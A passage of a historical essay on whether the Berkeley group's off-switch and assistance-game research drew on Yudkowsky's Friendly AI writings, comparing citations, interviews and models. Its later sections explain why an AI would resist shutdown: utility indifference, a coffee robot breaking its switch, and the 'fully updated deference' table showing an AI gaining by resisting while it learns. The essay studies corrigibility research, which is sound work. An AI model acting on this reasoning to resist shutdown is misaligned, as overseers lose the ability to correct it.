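### Russell's research agenda with Dewey

An article from before CIRL is better evidence of which work Russell knew. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists research that could help make AI safe and useful. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. Max Tegmark is a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which later helped fund the three Berkeley papers. Dewey had proposed the value learner in 2011.

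The article discusses value learning under the heading of validity, which means ensuring that a system doesn't behave in unwanted ways even when it meets its formal requirements. Russell and colleagues say that it may not be practical to write down human preferences for an AI that acts in many domains. They cite Soares's report *The Value Learning Problem* and MIRI's research agenda for the resulting difficulty of aligning the AI's values with people's. Their example is a utility function that covers a whole body of law. Nobody knows how to write one, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because lawmakers expect people to apply laws flexibly, using values they already have.

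A very capable agent that is rewarded for good behaviour may try to take control of the reward signal, so the article calls for systems that can learn values while they are running. It first suggests inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), citing Russell's 1998 paper and his 2000 paper with Ng. It also refers readers to Bostrom's review of ways to specify goals indirectly.

The article discusses shutdown separately, under the heading of control, a problem it sums up as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" It explains that a system pursuing a task would rationally avoid being switched off or given a new purpose. It cites the corrigibility paper for the possibility of designing utility functions or decision processes that remove this incentive.

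Before the CIRL paper appeared, Russell had thus put his name to a document that offered his own technique as a possible answer to the value problem as MIRI described it. This is the strongest evidence in the reference lists that he learned of the problem from Friendly AI writers and approached it with tools from his own field.

The article doesn't suggest that a machine might accept shutdown because it is unsure of its values, an idea that would have linked its two discussions. Yudkowsky had suggested this in 2001, and the Berkeley group did so in the off-switch paper. If Dewey had told Russell about the idea by 2015, the article they wrote together doesn't show it. The idea may therefore have come later, as the group worked on CIRL, although an article listing research topics didn't need to explain every idea its authors knew.

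The references may not reflect Russell's own reading. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft, and Dewey knew the MIRI literature well. The acknowledgements also thank Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when the letter came out. Six of the 85 references are MIRI technical reports, and Yudkowsky co-wrote two other papers on the list. The list includes none of his own texts on Friendly AI, although it does include a paper by Tegmark with "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

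### Testing the silence

Lack of space does not explain much about a missing reference. The CIRL paper cites a study of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to support a passing remark about software bugs. The dissertation lists 181 references, and one more would have added two lines.

The low standing of unreviewed work is a better explanation, since *Creating Friendly AI* never appeared in a journal. But the group did cite informal sources. The off-switch paper cites a news article and a think tank debate, and the inverse reward design paper cites the blog post about the racing boat. The group used these sources to illustrate opinions or failures, and may have been more reluctant to credit a central idea to a self-published text, particularly one with an unfamiliar vocabulary.

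Hadfield-Menell has said that the CIRL paper left out some of the thinking behind it. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he explained that people will have to describe their goals to increasingly advanced AI systems, and that this matters for existential risk. Shortly afterwards, Filan asked him about the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to these systems, and said he hadn't got this idea from the paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that it was probably part of the motivation, but "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

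His remark was about communicating goals to AI, not about citing Yudkowsky, and he did not say that the group had removed any references. But it shows that the published paper does not fully explain why the group wrote it, so the single sentence citing Bostrom may understate how much concern about superintelligence influenced the work. The remark is much weaker evidence about where the mathematics came from, because the group had no comparable reason to hide a technical source.

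The lists can also be checked against works that the group certainly knew:

| Work | References | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Corrigibility paper | Wiener's 1960 essay | Russell's 1998 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, research priorities | 85 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, CIRL | 26 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | 13 | No | Yes | No | No |
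| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, inverse reward design | 24 | No | No | No | No |
| Hadfield-Menell, dissertation | 181 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors cited Bostrom's book, Wiener's essay and Russell's 1998 paper in the CIRL paper. Only one of their three later works cites any of these sources, and it cites just one. Even Hadfield-Menell's dissertation cites neither Wiener, whose warning opens the CIRL paper, nor *Human Compatible*, which one of his supervisors wrote. People choose references to suit their argument, so a missing reference is weak evidence that they haven't read the source.

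Dewey is an even clearer case. He co-wrote a discussion of how machines could learn values, and it doesn't cite his own 2011 paper on that subject. He obviously knew about the paper, so other people's failure to cite it is weak evidence that they had never seen it.

A missing citation should change one's mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that the group took the design from Yudkowsky's 2001 text. If borrowers would have cited the text half the time, the missing citation lowers that chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. If they would have cited it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. Finding no citation in several papers by the same people adds less evidence than it seems to, because whatever kept the text out of one paper probably kept it out of the others.

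The citations the group did make are more informative. The group credited Fern and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and the IRL literature for specific parts of their models, and explained how each model differed from earlier ones. Any unacknowledged influence from Yudkowsky would have to be on the general idea of an uncertain machine, since other sources account for most of the formal structure.

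### Credit in recent papers

Recent work on uncertain objectives tends to start from the Berkeley papers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, open with Russell's three principles and call the off-switch paper "seminal". Their introduction does not mention Friendly AI. In their version of the game, the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from such comparisons, then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things as they are or let her choose.

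Benavoli and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that a robot will defer to an error-prone human only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also found that she gains nothing by lying to it. The AI that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 would also learn from what its programmers told it and allow for their mistakes, so the paper's version of the off-switch game is in some ways closer to his proposal than the original game was. In their introduction, however, Benavoli and colleagues credit only the later line of work for the idea that uncertainty makes a machine defer.

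Research on the danger of fixed goals credits a wider range of earlier work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. To avoid this without limiting the AI's abilities, its designers would have to give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper's introduction cites *Human Compatible*, three works by Bostrom, and a 2020 paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote. It does not mention Yudkowsky, although he had argued in 2001 that an AI should not treat any fixed description of Friendliness as final.

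Two introductions are too few to establish how the field assigns credit, and papers written a decade later cannot show what the Berkeley group had read in 2015. They do show how easily researchers can lose track of an early source. Researchers who learn about uncertain machines from the Berkeley papers will find no reference there to *Creating Friendly AI*, and if they cite only what they have read, their own papers will omit it too.

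## How do the people involved say the ideas arose?

Russell traces his approach to an evening on the Paris metro. He was on sabbatical from Berkeley and was learning the tenor part of Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. In a Quanta Magazine article about *Human Compatible*, he said it "just sprang into my mind" that the purpose of AI was in some sense the overall quality of human experience. He then wondered how a machine could know what that was.

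A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance in the German foreign ministry, he talked with Bostrom about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). "That was where the two things came together," he said. If machines don't know what people prefer, they could use some form of IRL to find out. After his sabbatical, he returned to Berkeley and started working on CIRL with his colleagues.

Russell doesn't mention Yudkowsky or MIRI in this story, but he does mention Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) explained both external reference semantics and Dewey's value learner. By his own account, then, Russell was talking to the most likely intermediary when he connected his goal for AI with his technique. Russell says only that they discussed IRL, his own specialty, so Bostrom may have described a machine that is uncertain of its values, or he may mostly have listened.

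The word "uncertain" in this part of the article is also the journalist's. Russell's quoted words are that machines "could do some kind of inverse reinforcement learning to learn more". A machine that has to learn what people want won't necessarily let them switch it off. So the story accounts for the learning in CIRL, but not for the argument of the off-switch game, which is the part that most resembles Friendly AI.

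### Conflicting dates

Quanta Magazine dates the metro journey to 2014, and the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* places it on a winter evening that year. But *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville's interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, puts it "nearly 10 years ago". The reprinted interview gives no year, but it probably dates from between 2019 and 2021, because it discusses *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, and calls General Sir Nick Carter the head of the British Armed Forces, a post he left in November 2021. Taken literally, "nearly 10 years" would therefore put the journey between about 2010 and 2012.

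An earlier date would mean that Russell had his first idea before *Superintelligence* appeared, and before most of his recorded contact with people in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles. But 2014 is more likely, because the phrase "nearly 10 years ago" is de Quetteville's own, and journalists often round such figures. In either case, the conversation with Bostrom came later.

The two interviews agree about the metro, the music and the thought itself. Russell told de Quetteville that the idea came "in a flash" and that he "tucked it away", which fits a gap of some months before he spoke to Bostrom, though de Quetteville doesn't mention that conversation. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because every version comes from Russell.

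He told the story at least five years after the event, in interviews about a book. A sudden idea on a train makes a good opening for a magazine article, and someone who repeats such a story may come to remember the telling better than the event. Gradual influences, such as conversations at conferences or a half-read chapter, are easy to leave out, just as Otto Loewi forgot his own earlier report.

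### Russell in 2014 and 2015

Statements from the time are a better guide. In November 2014 Russell commented on the risks of AI on the website Edge, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarized his comment in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He found many arguments for concern unconvincing, but considered those of Omohundro, who had written about self-preservation in machines, more substantial. Russell was therefore crediting someone else with the problem at about the time when, by his later account, he was finding a solution.

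In March 2015, Stuart Russell gave an interview at a physics conference in Texas, which Quanta Magazine published as *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He said he was working on how a machine could get an approximation of the values people would like it to have, and that one answer was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). He gave the example of a household robot that sees someone crawl out of bed, grind "some brown round things" in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. The CIRL paper also used morning coffee as an example the following year, to explain why the robot shouldn't want a cup for itself.

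So Russell had connected human values with IRL by early 2015, as he later said. He didn't mention the metro or the foreign ministry in the published interview, though the magazine had edited and condensed it.

He did discuss where his concern about AI came from. The first edition of his textbook, which the magazine dates to 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because he felt AI researchers weren't thinking about that question much. That edition came out several years before *Creating Friendly AI*. He added that "the community" had refined its arguments over the last few years, and that the most convincing one was about a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function. He illustrated it with the paperclip example from Bostrom's book. His general worry was therefore his own, or at least older than Friendly AI, but he learned the more precise argument partly from others.

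The published interview does not include the idea that uncertainty could keep a machine safe. Russell asked whether anyone could prove that a self-modifying system would never overwrite "their original goals as set by the humans". When the interviewer pointed out that people's values differ, Russell suggested that machines might do nothing where those values conflict, but he thought designers would have to build in value functions. He expected an industry to develop to supply them.

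These remarks are compatible with assistance games. The robot in CIRL has a permanent goal of serving the human, and a designer would want to be sure that it keeps this goal. But Russell was talking about controlling machines whose goals might be wrong, and he didn't say that they should be designed to allow for that possibility, though he had an obvious opportunity to. He probably hadn't yet worked out that argument, or didn't yet consider it important. If he had taken the whole design from Bostrom in 2014, his remarks would probably include more of it.

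### Hadfield-Menell's account

Hadfield-Menell discussed the three Berkeley papers in 2021 with Filan, who was also one of Russell's students. He said that the off-switch paper "really came from two places", one of which was the corrigibility paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others. That paper had inspired the Berkeley group, who wanted to translate some of its ideas into an assistance game.

The other was Russell's experience of talking to AI researchers about existential risk. They often replied that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. The group thought it fairly clear that a system with a task has a reason to prevent this, and wanted to show this with a simple model. Hadfield-Menell doubted that the paper had changed many minds, mainly because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other subjects.

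"The Off-Switch Game" describes its model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem. The paper's first author later used the stronger word "inspired," which establishes that work Yudkowsky took part in directly influenced the game.

By Hadfield-Menell's account, the Berkeley group took its question from MIRI but answered it differently. Soares and his co-authors' model included no human whose behaviour the agent could learn from, and they assumed that the agent could learn nothing more about its utility. Under those assumptions, Hadfield-Menell said, the only way to make a system accept oversight is to make it indifferent, by adjusting its utilities so that it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. The off-switch game needs no such adjustment, because the robot can learn from the human's decision.

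He traced the broader idea of assistance games to ordinary engineering. Earlier in his doctorate he had worked on motion planning for robots, where he had to make sure that the tests and simulations captured what he really wanted. Nobody needed a formal theory of this because a failed laboratory experiment does little harm. Once systems leave the laboratory, designers often have to get the details right on the first attempt. He described assistance games as a way to study the part of AI research that happens outside the machine, where somebody decides what the machine should do.

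Inverse reward design grew out of the two earlier papers. The group had argued that machines should be uncertain about their objectives, but had not decided what form that uncertainty should take. They noticed that AI researchers had long used reward functions to communicate goals, and reasoned that a written reward function probably contains a lot of information about the intended one.

Hadfield-Menell also recalled that his first attempt to make the robot plan for the worst case "totally failed", and that he took a long time to trace the failure to arbitrary constants in the inferred reward functions. He solved the problem with the reference point used in the published method. Yudkowsky's texts contain no algorithm in which this difficulty could arise, so the group must have found this part of the method through its own work or in other technical literature.

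The off-switch paper also led to a project with Smitha Milli on whether robots should be obedient. In a repeated version of the game, a person ordered one of ten actions and the robot decided whether to obey. A robot that weighed each order against its own beliefs did better than one that always obeyed. This result troubled the researchers, because people seem to want an off switch that always works. They then hid from the robot some of the features that mattered to the person. If enough were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong and disobey in the first round.

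In this account, each project led to a question that the group studied in the next, as often happens within a single research group. The group therefore probably wasn't working through a list of Yudkowsky's proposals, but the account doesn't show where the first idea of an uncertain machine came from.

Hadfield-Menell was speaking five years after the off-switch paper, and his memory of it was imperfect. When he discussed whether a robot should overestimate or underestimate how rational people are, he gave one answer, doubted it, and said he would have to reread that section. His statement about the corrigibility paper is more reliable, because the group cited that paper in 2016.

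### Contact between the two groups

MIRI's leaders did not expect others to solve the problem of AI friendliness. In a conversation about strategy that MIRI (2014) published in January, Yudkowsky said that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He was more interested in assembling people to do the research than people to influence others. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, added that MIRI had to make technical progress because no one else would.

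On 28 February 2014, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Russell about AI. Steinhardt had already debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, and the interview took place two years before the CIRL paper. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarizes Russell's main points, so it doesn't record what he might have learned from Steinhardt.

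Russell was already on CSER's advisory board. That May, Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) reported that he had joined two other board members, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, and the physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI.

The two circles came much closer in January 2015, when Russell drafted the open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser among the early signatories. In the *February 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told MIRI's supporters that the letter cited several of the institute's papers. A Future of Life Institute survey of research topics credits Russell, Dewey, Soares and Muehlhauser, among many others, with suggestions.

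Contact continued while the Berkeley group was developing its models. In its September 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed a recorded talk by Hadfield-Menell called "The Off-Switch" and announced a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI.

From 2014 onwards, Russell had many opportunities to hear about Friendly AI from people who knew it well, so it is hard to argue that the Berkeley group worked in isolation. But people can sign the same letter without exchanging technical ideas, and none of these documents describes a conversation about machines that are uncertain of their goals.

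People close to MIRI wondered about the connection at the time. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's Edge comment, one reader found it striking that a mainstream researcher was expressing something close to MIRI's view, and asked whether Russell had personally interacted with the institute. Two people replied that Russell's textbook mentions Yudkowsky, but nobody described a meeting. The reader thought MIRI deserved credit either way, for persuading Russell or for reaching the view before he did.

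### Who coined "value alignment"?

Participants remember one exchange in more detail, in which MIRI got a new name for the problem from Russell. By late 2014 MIRI wanted to replace "Friendly AI" in its research agenda. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter who writes as a member of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute that year, before anyone used it publicly as the name of the field. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

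Russell used the term "value alignment" in his Edge comment, which Galef (2014) had recommended in *November 2014 Newsletter* by 26 November. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the commenter davidad traces the shorter term "AI alignment" to Russell's comment, through Rob Bensinger of MIRI and then Yudkowsky, who adopted it in 2015. The online encyclopedia entry *AI alignment*, on Arbital, also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem".

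Russell may disagree. Another commenter in the discussion of the term's origin reports asking him about it at a public event and being told that he did not coin the name of the problem. This account is second-hand, and it isn't clear which name he meant. He could have introduced "value alignment problem" and been denying only that he coined the later "AI alignment". Earlier MIRI papers had already occasionally described AI as aligned with human values.

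MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think that learning values was the whole problem, whereas the Berkeley group made learning values central. The two groups thus began using the same vocabulary but disagreed about what it covered.

Shared vocabulary after 2014 is almost useless as evidence that the Berkeley group borrowed from Friendly AI, because MIRI seems to have taken the most prominent shared term from Russell. However, if the MIRI member's memory is right, Russell was discussing the problem directly with MIRI by the autumn of 2014, around the time of his conversation with Bostrom and before the March 2015 interview in which he didn't mention uncertainty as a safeguard.

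### Hibbard's agent

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a third version of the idea in 2012. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, gave his paper a prize for the best work on AI safety at a conference. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, written after he read Russell's book, Hibbard (2019) compared the book's three principles one by one with his paper. He wrote that the paper had since been "largely forgotten", and that he saw Russell's agreement as a form of vindication.

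His agent resembles Hutter's AIXI, but it models its surroundings as a single program with a finite number of states and some randomness. If the agent looked only a limited distance into the future, a computer could run it in principle, but the calculation would be far too large in practice.

In the first of two stages, an agent builds a model of the world, including a model of each person's preferences, and takes no action. A second agent then takes over and acts. To score a possible future, it gives its models of people living now an interactive visualization of that future, and each model outputs a utility between 0 and 1. The second agent keeps relearning its models, perhaps at every step.

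Before adding up these scores, Hibbard put each one through a function that rises more slowly as the score increases, so that the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. With the square root, for example, raising someone's score from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the total, while raising it from 0.64 to 0.69 adds only 0.03. Hibbard called this "a hack", but doubted that a good theoretical answer exists.

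| Russell's principle | Hibbard's agent | The robot in CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| The only objective is to satisfy human preferences | Maximizes a total based on modelled utilities for every person | Maximizes the reward of one human |
| The machine is initially uncertain about them | Knows nothing about preferences at first, and does not act until it has a model of them | Starts with a probability distribution and acts while it learns |
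| Human behaviour is the main source of information | Learns from its interactions with its environment, including people | Learns from the human's actions, some of which may be meant to teach it |

The match is real but loose. Hibbard's agent is most uncertain before it can affect anything, whereas the CIRL robot must help someone while still unsure. Hibbard also found similarities beyond the three principles. For example, Russell advises designers to give some probability to every logically possible preference, and Hibbard says his agent does this. But he lists nothing about a machine that lets people switch it off because it might be wrong, so his agent is little help in judging how easily someone could arrive at that argument independently.

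Hibbard doesn't suggest that Russell took anything from him. If Russell had never read the 2012 paper, then two designs can fit the same three principles without either being based on the other. That would weaken any argument for direct borrowing from Yudkowsky that relies on a similar match. However, the principles are broad, and Hibbard was looking for similarities to his own work.

Hibbard's agent isn't a clear example of independent reinvention either, because he had known Yudkowsky's views for years. In 2001 he proposed machines that would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and have what they learned built in as their emotional values. Yudkowsky argued in the essay *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. By 2012 Hibbard had good reason to look for a design that learned what people value instead of how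 they look when pleased.

Hibbard seems to have worked without IRL, and he called his failure to cite that research a weakness of the 2012 paper. He shared a problem with the Friendly AI writers and built his solution mainly from Hutter's mathematics, much as Russell later built his from IRL. His case makes it more believable that the Berkeley group took the problem from one field and the method from another. The institute that gave Hibbard the prize knew his design and was in contact with Russell two years later, so it could have passed the design on, but there is no sign that anyone did. Hibbard and Russell started from different technical frameworks, so any older source they shared would have to be as general as probability and utility theory.

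In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell said he had independently come up with an example that the philosopher L. A. Paul uses to show that people don't fully know their own preferences. The example is the durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others can't bear. Russell had never tried one, so he couldn't know which group he belonged to. Few foods divide people so sharply, so two writers looking for one could easily both choose the durian, even though such an odd shared example would normally suggest borrowing.

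## How alike are the ideas once they are set side by side?

The closest match is between *Creating Friendly AI* and the inverse reward design paper. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted an AI's goals to be "hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of Friendliness". In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a designed reward function should be "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In both designs, a person imperfectly describes a goal that the machine can't observe directly, and the machine infers the goal from that description.

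The similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing. Anyone who wants a machine to stop taking instructions literally has to deny that the instruction defines the goal, and "definition" is an obvious word to use. The two sentences also describe slightly different things. Yudkowsky means the goals the AI currently acts on, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mean the evidence from which their robot infers a range of possible goals.

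The two designs handle omissions differently. Silence about action X makes Yudkowsky's AI slightly more confident that X is Friendly, whereas Rob learns nothing from Alice's silence about lava. Yudkowsky's arithmetic could also give Rob's answer, because the probability that X is Friendly stays at 90% if programmers who have never thought about X are equally likely to stay silent whether it is good or bad. But the AI would need to know what the programmers were thinking about. Inverse reward design gets this information from the training environment, while Yudkowsky's numerical examples don't include it.

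*Creating Friendly AI* contains another close match with the off-switch game. A series of imaginary conversations begins with an AI turning the universe into copies of its programmer and ends with a version that behaves well. This last AI still thinks that making the copies is probably its goal, but it reasons that checking will delay it by ten seconds if it is right, while going ahead could wipe out the American Midwest if it is wrong. So it asks, and the programmer says no. The robot in the off-switch game can also announce its plan and wait for an answer.

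### What follows from Bayes's rule alone

Many of the shared features follow once a designer treats the goal as uncertain and people as a source of evidence about it, so they cannot show who read whom. The machine will allow for people's mistakes and give more weight to a source that rarely raises false alarms. It will have a reason to keep any source that could still change its decision, but that reason will weaken as it learns. The off-switch result rests on the value of free information, which Yudkowsky argued for informally and Dewey's formula implies.

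Optional features would be better evidence of whether one design influenced the other, and Yudkowsky's has many. He proposed an AI that doubts its own source code. He also proposed a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment and look for the point where it first decided to hide something. In his "wisdom tournaments", the AI imagines how it would have coped with a crisis if its goal system had been worse. None of these features is in the three Berkeley papers, whose distinctive features come from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and linguistics.

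The ideas match in outline but differ in detail. This would be surprising if the group had worked directly from the 2001 text, but it fits both independent reinvention and borrowing from a short summary such as Bostrom's.

### Who knows the answer?

| | *Creating Friendly AI* | Coherent extrapolated volition | Berkeley papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the machine unsure of? | What Friendliness is | What humanity would want if it knew more and thought better | One person's reward function |
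| Does any human know the answer? | Programmers know part of it, but could all be wrong | No | Yes, from the start |
| What counts as evidence? | Programmers' statements, the causes of those statements, and facts about the world | People's minds | Actions, a written reward function, or use of an off switch |
| What is the human's role? | A source of messages | A mind to extrapolate | A player in CIRL, and a fixed rule for choosing in the other two |
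| What if the true objective is not among the hypotheses? | The AI should question its own framework | The programmers can stop the project before the final launch | The robot can become confidently wrong |

The largest difference, in the second row, is whether people can be wrong about what is good. Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. In an assistance game, the human may choose badly but can't be mistaken about what is good, because the human's own reward function defines it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) states that the human knows the utility function "by definition".

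Hadfield-Menell was less strict about this in his interview with Filan. He said that θ, which describes what the human wants in CIRL, could stand for the kind of welfare function that moral philosophers discuss. Its connection to behaviour might then be extremely complicated, and it might no longer be reasonable to assume that the human knows it at the start. θ could also stand for how somebody feels from day to day, but then it wouldn't stay fixed. The moral reading brings CIRL close to coherent extrapolated volition. However, the 2016 paper assumes that the human observes θ, so this similarity came from a later interpretation of the model.

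### Is the human a player?

In CIRL, the human can choose actions in order to teach the robot, which Yudkowsky's programmers never do in his numerical examples. The off-switch game is closer to his design because its human follows a fixed rule and the robot works out its best response to that rule, much as Yudkowsky's AI responds to programmers with known error rates.

Wängberg and colleagues objected that this was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players. They replaced the error-prone human with a rational one whose preferences are sometimes reversed. For example, someone who decides correctly 90% of the time becomes someone who wants the better outcome with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1. The robot then needs only five numbers:

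- the probability that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is good
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is bad

Yudkowsky's example of action X supplies three of these. The action is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, and the programmer wrongly objects in only 9 of them. In the other 10,000, the programmer objects in 9,000. To complete the list, suppose a Friendly action is worth 1 and an unFriendly one −1. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. Announcing X and going ahead unless the programmer objects has an expected value of about 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the AI should wait.

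The calculation shows that Yudkowsky's programmers could replace the human in the off-switch game without changing the mathematics, although he did not assign values to this example or prove a general theorem about waiting. So in that game, whether the human's response depends on how good the action is matters more than whether the human is treated as a player or as part of the environment.

### Different motives

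Yudkowsky was concerned with an AI that might very quickly improve far beyond the human level. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. The AI would be able to rewrite itself, so its goals had to survive the rewriting. The robots in the Berkeley models can't rewrite themselves. The researchers specify the robots' learning rule and list of possible objectives as part of the problem.

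The Berkeley group had a wider range of systems in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the two players in the off-switch game could, at the most extreme, represent all of humanity and all AI systems. Their paper on inverse reward design uses a vacuum cleaner and a robot crossing a lawn as examples. When Filan asked about short-term benefits, Hadfield-Menell discussed Facebook's recommendation systems, which he said could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

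He also told Filan that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own" (x-risk is existential risk). He thought existing methods could not keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty in a system advanced enough to be dangerous. He saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was writing for people who intended to build a Friendly AI, including those at his own institute.

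This difference does not rule out borrowing. Flight recorders and self-rewriting goal systems are the parts of Yudkowsky's design that would best identify him as the source, but the Berkeley group wanted results about ordinary robots. They would have had little use for these parts and could have dropped them.

### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two co-authors posed the shutdown problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the aim as adding something to a given utility function so that the agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before.

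A robot that fetches coffee shows the difficulty. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and being switched off is worth 0. The robot gains by disabling its switch. If its designers make being switched off worth 12, it gains by getting somebody to press the switch. Only at exactly 10 does it have no reason to interfere either way. This approach is known as utility indifference, and in general it adds a correction to the robot's utility whenever somebody switches it off:

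correction = expected utility if left on − expected utility if switched off

The correction has to match what the robot itself expects. If the coffee machine is broken and the robot expects only 7 from carrying on, it should also get 7 for being switched off.

However, an indifferent robot doesn't value its switch. If it cares at all about time, it will break the switch to get the coffee a second sooner. The robot also learns nothing when somebody presses the switch. If it was about to pour coffee over a laptop, the press would stop it but give it no reason to suspect that the plan was bad.

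Wängberg and colleagues list indifference and uncertainty as separate ways to make a machine correctable. They credit indifference to work that Armstrong began publishing in 2010, and uncertainty to the Berkeley group's 2016 papers. They also list two other approaches: preventing the agent from learning that anyone could shut it down, and making it prefer being off. Yudkowsky's 2001 rule against relying on an AI's ignorance would have excluded the first of these.

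Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how indifference can arise within their own model. Suppose the human lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of whether the action is good. If the action has an average value of *U*, waiting is worth

*p* × *U* + (1 − *p*) × 0

Acting at once is worth *U* and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting always falls between these two, so waiting can at most equal the better option, which happens if *U* is zero or if the human's response is certain in advance. The robot is therefore indifferent at best, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the result Soares and his co-authors obtained.

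The robot is no longer indifferent when the human's choice depends on the value of the action, because pressing the switch is then evidence that the action was bad. The 2015 model did not include this kind of learning, although Yudkowsky had given programmers' objections a similar role in 2001. A reader who went to the 2015 paper for the shutdown problem would therefore not have found Yudkowsky's earlier solution in its mathematics. This fits Hadfield-Menell's account of taking the question from MIRI and answering it differently.

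### When the machine has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an uncertain robot has less reason to defer as it learns. They mention the idea that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences needs no off switch, since it will always do what that person wants. But they add that the robot could still choose a disastrous plan if it lacks some fact about the world that the person knows.

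Yudkowsky turned the difficulty into an objection in an essay from about 2017, *Problem of fully updated deference*. He considers an AI with several candidate utility functions and a rule for learning which one is correct. People know something about the answer that the AI doesn't, so it seems that the AI should let them shut it down and pursue the goal themselves.

Suppose there are three candidates, all equally likely, and the best outcome for one is worthless under the other two. People working without the AI would achieve 60% of what it could achieve if it knew the right function. The AI's options might then be:

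| Option | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pick one candidate and pursue it | 33% |
| Let people switch it off and do the work themselves | 60% |
| Resist, study people until it is 90% likely to identify the right function, then pursue that function | 90% |

An AI that is unsure what people want does better to accept shutdown than to act on a guess, but it does better still to study people first. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves out the option of studying people first, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it in their conclusion.

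The essay considers several repairs. Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. But the AI defers only if it expects people to do well by the right function, and then their behaviour must carry information about it. Perhaps people could act in ways that are fairly good under every remaining candidate, so that their actions reveal nothing, but the AI could then probably find an action that was even better under all of them. The AI might also have doubts that no observation could resolve. It would then act on the average of the remaining candidates, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies, and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

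The same problem affects the learning rule. If a mistake in the rule leads the AI towards something other than human values, the AI will resist the designers' attempts to replace the rule, just as an AI with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal.

Yudkowsky wants an AI that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people are trying to stop it. He compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which someone must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever choice the person makes will be fatal. Yudkowsky suggests that decision theories designed for such puzzles might help, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

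### Russell's reply

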